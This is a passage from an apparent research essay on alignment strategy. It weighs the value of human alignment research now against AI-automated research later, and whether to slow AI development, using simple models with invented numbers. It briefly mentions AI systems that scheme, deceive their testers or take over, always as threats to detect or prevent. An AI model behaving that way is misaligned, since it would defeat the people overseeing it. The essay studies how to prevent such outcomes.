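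The contrast is less sharp in practice, because AI already speeds up some alignment research before the window opens. But the AI Futures Project agrees that extra time is more valuable late in takeoff, and prefers policies that add it then. It found that limiting capabilities research to a fixed share of a company's chips would add time mostly at relatively low levels of capability. A minimum age for the models used in research would slow progress less at first and more later.

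Carlsmith also gives the case against waiting. The amount of restraint available may not be fixed, and slowing down early could make it easier to slow down again. Companies and governments would get practice at coordinating, build some of the infrastructure they need and make stronger policies seem more realistic. He thinks people are right to be sceptical of a developer that races towards dangerous AI while promising to slow down at the last moment, because by then it will have built up momentum and its AI will be able to drive rapid progress. He finds no decisive argument for saving all the restraint for the sweet spot.

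Some early restraint would be justified even if it had only a small effect on later decisions. Suppose a 12-month slowdown inside the window is worth 20 field-years, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer will carry it out. The expected gain is 6 field-years. If the developer uses one of those months early, as practice, the remaining 11 are worth about 18 field-years. The practice is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the later slowdown from 30 per cent to just over 32 per cent.

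The best argument for Anthropic's 14-day rule may be that the company will learn whether it can keep capabilities researchers away from a new model and still let alignment researchers use it. Two weeks of delay per model add little to the window. Lifland also values the rule partly as practice.

Another danger of waiting is that people may not agree on when the right moment has come. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone accepts that AI has fully automated coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could arrive in early 2028 if nobody slows down. He argues that in many of the futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment during takeoff, people can avoid catastrophe only by pausing or slowing sharply within the next 6 to 12 months. On that schedule, a slowdown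 that began in mid-2027 would start at about the time the window opened, so there is hardly any difference between slowing down early and slowing down late. The companies would have to agree before then on the terms of the slowdown and on how to check one another.

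## What human work done now is worth if the window is long, short or absent

Researchers have to choose their projects before they know how long the window will last, or whether anyone will slow AI down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people finish 3 field-years of alignment research before AI can take over most of the work, and that three futures are equally likely. In the first, the window lasts 18 months and research runs at 50 times today's speed, which adds 75 field-years. In the second, it lasts two months and research runs at 20 times today's speed, which adds about 3.3. In the third, there is no window and AI adds nothing.

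The example also needs an assumption about how much research alignment requires. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be of any order of magnitude from 1 to 1,000 field-years, so that 1 to 10 is as likely as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt proposes this kind of assumption for problems where people don't know the difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten. If *R* is the total number of field-years done in time, then:

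*chance of success = log(R) ÷ log(1,000)*

Each doubling of *R* adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, so the value of an extra field-year is proportional to 1/*R* and falls as the total grows. The table shows the effect of adding 0.1 field-years of human work. The field had roughly 600 people in 2025, so this is equivalent to about 60 people working for a year.

| World | Total research (field-years) | Chance of success | Gain from 0.1 more field-years (percentage points) | Share of the value of that work |
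|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long window | 78 | 63% | 0.02 | 3% |
| Short window | 6.3 | 27% | 0.23 | 31% |
| No window | 3 | 16% | 0.48 | 66% |

Someone certain of a long window would value a little more human research at one twenty-sixth of what someone certain of no window would. Someone who thinks a long window, a short window and no window are equally likely would still value it at half the no-window figure, and about two-thirds of that value would come from the case where AI never helps. The prospect of automation therefore greatly reduces the value of human research only if a long window is close to certain.

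Ord made a similar calculation in an online discussion about leaving research to future AI. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will do over 100 times as much work on a topic before anyone needs the results, the value of working on it now roughly halves. A 90 per cent chance cuts it to about a tenth. Ord finds it hard to be more than 90 per cent confident that AI will do this for most topics, because AI might become good at engineering long before philosophy, outsiders might not get access to the best tools, and people might need the results earlier than expected.

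Each world's share of the value of direct work also depends on how likely that world is. Carlsmith thinks the no-window world is unlikely, at least in terms of raw ability. If its probability were 10 per cent and the long-window and short-window worlds had 45 per cent each, the short-window world would account for 65 per cent of the value and the no-window world for 30 per cent.

### How the assumed difficulty decides the result

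In the example so far, a short window makes human research more valuable because AI will do less of it, as people often say. This stops being true if alignment always needs at least 10 field-years. The short window reaches only 6.3 field-years and the no-window world 3, so both worlds fail with or without a little more human work, and that work is valuable only if the window is long.

| Assumption about the research needed | No window | Short window | Long window |
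|---|---|---|---|
| Any order of magnitude from 1 to 1,000 field-years | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| The same, but never less than 5 | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| The same, but never less than 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Every whole number from 1 to 1,000 equally likely | 33% | 33% | 33% |

These are shares of the value, which also changes. With a minimum of 10 field-years, the average benefit of direct human work across the three worlds falls by 96 per cent, and all of the remaining benefit comes from the world with the long window.

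If at least 100 field-years were needed, even the 78 in the long window would be too few, and direct work would be worthless whether the window is long, short or absent. Yudkowsky's guess about what researchers like today's would achieve in a century implies something like this.

Cotton-Barratt lists projects with a known minimum amount of work among the cases where the simple model fails. If a project combines a step of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work, nobody can finish it with 900. Alignment may include some predictable work, such as repeating every promising result on a large model to check that it holds.

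The last row of the table describes problems in which each unit of work is as useful as the one before. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a pile of trash. Running known safety tests on each new model is somewhat like this, but finding out how to align a superintelligence probably isn't.

Solving some alignment problems would help even if others remained open, so it seems too pessimistic to assume that overall progress is no greater than progress on the least-solved problem. Better monitoring, for example, might catch a scheming model that nobody knew how to align. But one unsolved problem may be enough to allow a takeover, so progress on the others could be worth less than it seems.

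I would therefore give some weight to both assumptions, with more on the first. But the large share for the no-window world comes from futures where alignment turns out to be fairly easy. If people will do 3 field-years of research there anyway, a fourth changes the outcome only if the problem needs between 3 and 4 field-years. Someone working mainly for that world should choose methods that might be good enough if the problem is easy, and that companies could apply without much further research. In the same discussion, Ord suggests doing such a project on the assumption that no advanced AI advice will arrive in time.

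### When to work on a distant risk

This question is older than the plans to automate alignment. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on threats to humanity's survival. The main reason to wait was "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to know which research will help. Someone could spend ten years on the wrong risk, or on a problem that other people would have solved anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

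Some work is better done early, such as finding out whether people are heading in the wrong direction, improving their skills, or recruiting others. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could lead to a hundred hours of work later. Ord also mentioned research that has to happen in a long series of steps, but was least certain about this reason for starting early.

Much of this advice assumed there was plenty of time. In a survey Ord cited, the experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Many forecasters now think such AI could be a few years away. Researchers can also study systems that probably resemble the ones they worry about, so the difficulty of foreseeing what future systems will be like is a weaker reason to wait.

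Recruitment has also become less attractive. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that the effective altruism community, which has long worked on risks from AI, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At 25 per cent, a field takes about three years to double. AI could multiply the field's output many times in less time, so using AI well now has some of the advantages that Ord saw in building a movement.

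Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for doing more direct research early. If AI arrives soon, less research will have been done by then, so each extra piece matters more. Also, only people today can prepare for an early arrival, while many others will be able to prepare for a late one. Ord later added a postscript to the 2014 essay accepting this as a major reason for early research.

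Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away:

*value of work for early AI ÷ value of work for late AI = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work if AI is late ÷ total work if AI is early)*

Relevance means how well people can already tell what will be useful. Colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, estimated the ratios. Their medians were 0.22 for the probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which made work for early AI about 3.3 times as valuable as work for late AI, even though early AI was judged much less likely. But individual estimates of the total-work ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, with the other medians unchanged, work for late AI would have been about twice as valuable.

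In a second model, work attracts more work, so a field that is 1 per cent larger today stays 1 per cent larger. This removed the advantage of preparing for early AI, and work for late AI came out about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the models, and warned that both relied heavily on the assumption that every doubling of research is equally useful.

The first model corresponds to direct research in the three-world example. The long-window world has 26 times as much total work as the no-window world, so the no-window world matters more unless it is 26 times less likely. The second model is closer to work that makes later research more productive. If 1 per cent more human work always increased total research by 1 per cent, that extra work would be equally valuable in all three worlds.

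Success may also be worth more in some scenarios than in others. Forethought roughly estimates that, if people avoided a takeover, the future would be 30 to 50 per cent better with full automation of AI research in 2035 than in 2027. One reason is that slower change would give institutions more time to prevent a small group from seizing power. If the long window had a similar advantage, its share of the value of direct work would rise only from 3 to 4 per cent, because the windows differ much more in total research than in the value of success.

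### Making automated research more productive

Human researchers can also do work that makes later automated research more productive. If this work raises productivity by 10 per cent, the long window yields 7.5 more field-years of research, the short window yields a third of a field-year more, and the no-window world gains nothing. About 65 per cent of the value comes from the long window and 35 per cent from the short one. The long window gets more than 20 times as much extra research but less than twice the value, because each additional field-year there changes the outcome less.

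| Type of human work | No window | Short window | Long window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct results | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| Making automated research 10% more productive | 0% | 35% | 65% |

With these numbers, the 10 per cent improvement is worth 0.3 field-years of direct research, or about 180 people working for a year. If fewer people could achieve it in that time, preparation is the better use of their work. The case for preparation is much stronger if alignment needs at least 10 field-years, because the same improvement is then worth 7.5 field-years of direct research, more than twice what the whole field does before the window opens.

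A 10 per cent improvement may be a modest target. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes Greenblatt's optimistic guess that AI might make research 3 times as fast for one year and 10 times as fast for another. People might lose half of the benefit, partly because fitting new AI systems into real projects takes time, leaving about six extra years of progress. Preventing that loss would add roughly six more.

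In the three-world example, preventing the loss of half the automated research would raise the chance of success by about 9 percentage points in the long window and 4 in the short one. Much of the work is unglamorous. It includes building secure places for agents to run experiments, tools that help people find errors in agents' findings, and good tests for failures that don't yet have them. Africa wants funders to stop paying for people who mainly carry out well-specified experiments, and to invest instead in researchers with good judgement and the infrastructure that would let them direct many agents.

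Direct research can itself be a form of preparation. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts two models: if AI's work is simply added to human work, the results people produce today matter little, but if AI multiplies what people know how to do, experience gained today could be worth ten times as much later. A researcher who has spent two years on a problem can supervise agents working on it, much as a professor supervises students, even if the agents quickly surpass the researcher's own results.

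This suggests choosing projects partly for what people will learn from them. Training a model by a known method may teach researchers little that agents will need from them, while trying to define deception precisely could help them recognise a bad definition later. But this experience helps only if the people who have it get to supervise automated research. If a few companies run nearly all of that research, much of the field's expertise could go unused.

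### Leaving unfinished ideas for AI

Some alignment research has no hope of becoming practical within a few years if people do it without AI help. This includes much of agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal agents would reason and make decisions. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that this work can still be worth doing, because even a very incomplete research agenda gives people something to ask a capable AI to develop. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which ideas to pursue.

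Nesov's argument works even if timelines are short, but only if there is a window. If AI becomes dangerous before it can develop the agenda, the agenda goes unused. If the window lasts only two months, the agenda has to be clear enough for the AI to start on quickly. The argument therefore best supports research that would improve the use of a reasonably long window, which is almost the opposite of the case for direct results.

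In the comments on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Jurkovic pointed out that someone has to decide to allocate computing power to a research agenda. If a company's leaders don't take the agenda seriously, their AI researchers may never work on it. This makes it important to explain a theory well and persuade people outside the small group that developed it. Jurkovic also suggested leaving projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier.

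Another commenter replied that companies sell access to their best models, so outsiders could have AI work on their own agendas. That holds as long as companies keep selling access and outsiders can afford enough computing power. But a third commenter warned that progress may become so fast that a model released three months late is far behind the company's best internal model.

Charbel-Raphaël, also commenting on Nesov's argument, guessed that short timelines make such research about a tenth as useful. Researchers could spend the same hours on policy or on monitoring today's systems. A mistaken theory might also send thousands of automated researchers in the wrong direction. Theorists also have a motive to believe their work will remain valuable.

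Adding human ideas did not help the August agents, but agent foundations has no benchmarks like the ones they worked on. I think the most useful thing to leave behind may be a way to tell whether an idea is working. Agents given a half-finished theory with a clear test can improve the theory or discover that it is wrong.

### Work that needs years in sequence

Extra researchers and faster thinking won't help much with a project that mostly involves waiting. One reader of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* compared such projects to research on ageing, where scientists have to follow people for decades. AI may analyse the data very well, but somebody has to start collecting it first. An alignment equivalent would be a study of how people's ability to catch AI mistakes changes over two years of relying on AI.

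Suppose AI will be able to do alignment research two years from now, and a study takes two years and nobody can speed it up. If researchers start today, they will finish just in time, whether the window is long, short or absent. If they start three months late, they will finish too late if there is no window or if it lasts only two months, so the study will help only if the window is long. The same delay would hardly matter for a project that AI could later finish in a week.

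A three-year study started now would finish too late in the short-window and no-window worlds, but six months before the long window closes. So a project that takes years of sequential work isn't necessarily a good way to prepare for a short window, even though AI can't speed it up.

Faster thinking shortens long chains of reasoning more than it shortens long periods of observation. If AI thinks 20 times as fast as a person, it can do three years of step-by-step thinking in less than two months, which would just fit into the short window. Researchers should therefore ask how much of a project's length comes from thinking and how much from waiting for experiments, institutions or construction. *We're Not Ready* points out that good information security could take years to build. People can also begin building it before they know which alignment method will work.

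Ord cautions that starting early doesn't help if people work on the wrong problem, and the examples from business suggest that a lead of a couple of years is usually enough. The best candidates for an early start are therefore slow projects that would be useful under several theories of alignment, such as security or long-term records of how models behave.

### Does a missing window call for research or for slowing down?

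Extra research raises the chance of success most when there is no window, but the chance remains low. Doubling human research from 3 to 6 field-years raises the chance from 16 to 26 per cent. Reaching 50 per cent would take about 32 field-years in total, which means almost 29 more years at today's pace. Many people conclude that the main priority in this case is to slow AI down.

*We're Not Ready* puts the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10 per cent. It argues that adequate protection by then would be unrealistic, so ideally the world would pause now. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* asks researchers not to assume that, if timelines are short, direct research is the answer to the problems that would remain after alignment. It lists a pause among the alternatives.

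In a field of 600 people, one person does 1/600 of the field's research each year. Delaying the danger by 1/600 of a year, or about 15 hours, would give the whole field time to do the same amount of research. Someone with a 2 per cent chance of bringing about a month's delay would achieve that on average. But campaigning for a delay can backfire, and a delay at one company achieves little if a rival is about to build the same thing.

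The best reply is that a delay is valuable largely because of the work people do during it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* lists more time for safety research, philosophy and better policy among the main benefits. If half of all alignment researchers left for campaigning today, the danger would have to arrive three years later to keep total research at 3 field-years. If only a tenth left, a delay of four months would be enough. This supports moving some people into campaigning, especially those who would be good at policy, but not emptying the field.

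Research can also make a slowdown more likely. A clear demonstration that a model deceives its testers may persuade a government that ignored theoretical warnings, and researchers can develop ways to check that companies are keeping an agreement to slow down. But researchers may learn more slowly during a pause if they can study only existing models, so a year of delay could be worth less than a field-year.

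A slowdown also helps if there is a window. A year's delay raises the chance of success by about 21 percentage points if it comes inside the short window, compared with about 4 points if there is no window. Each extra year helps least when there is no window, even though that is when more time is most needed.

The type of slowdown also matters if alignment has a minimum requirement. If the minimum is 10 field-years, a two-year pause in the no-window world would not help, because it would bring the total to only 5. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord prefers a moratorium that would last until society found a compelling case for lifting it. At today's pace, the moratorium would have to last at least seven years to reach the minimum, and much longer to give a good chance of success, unless people found a way to use AI safely in the meantime.
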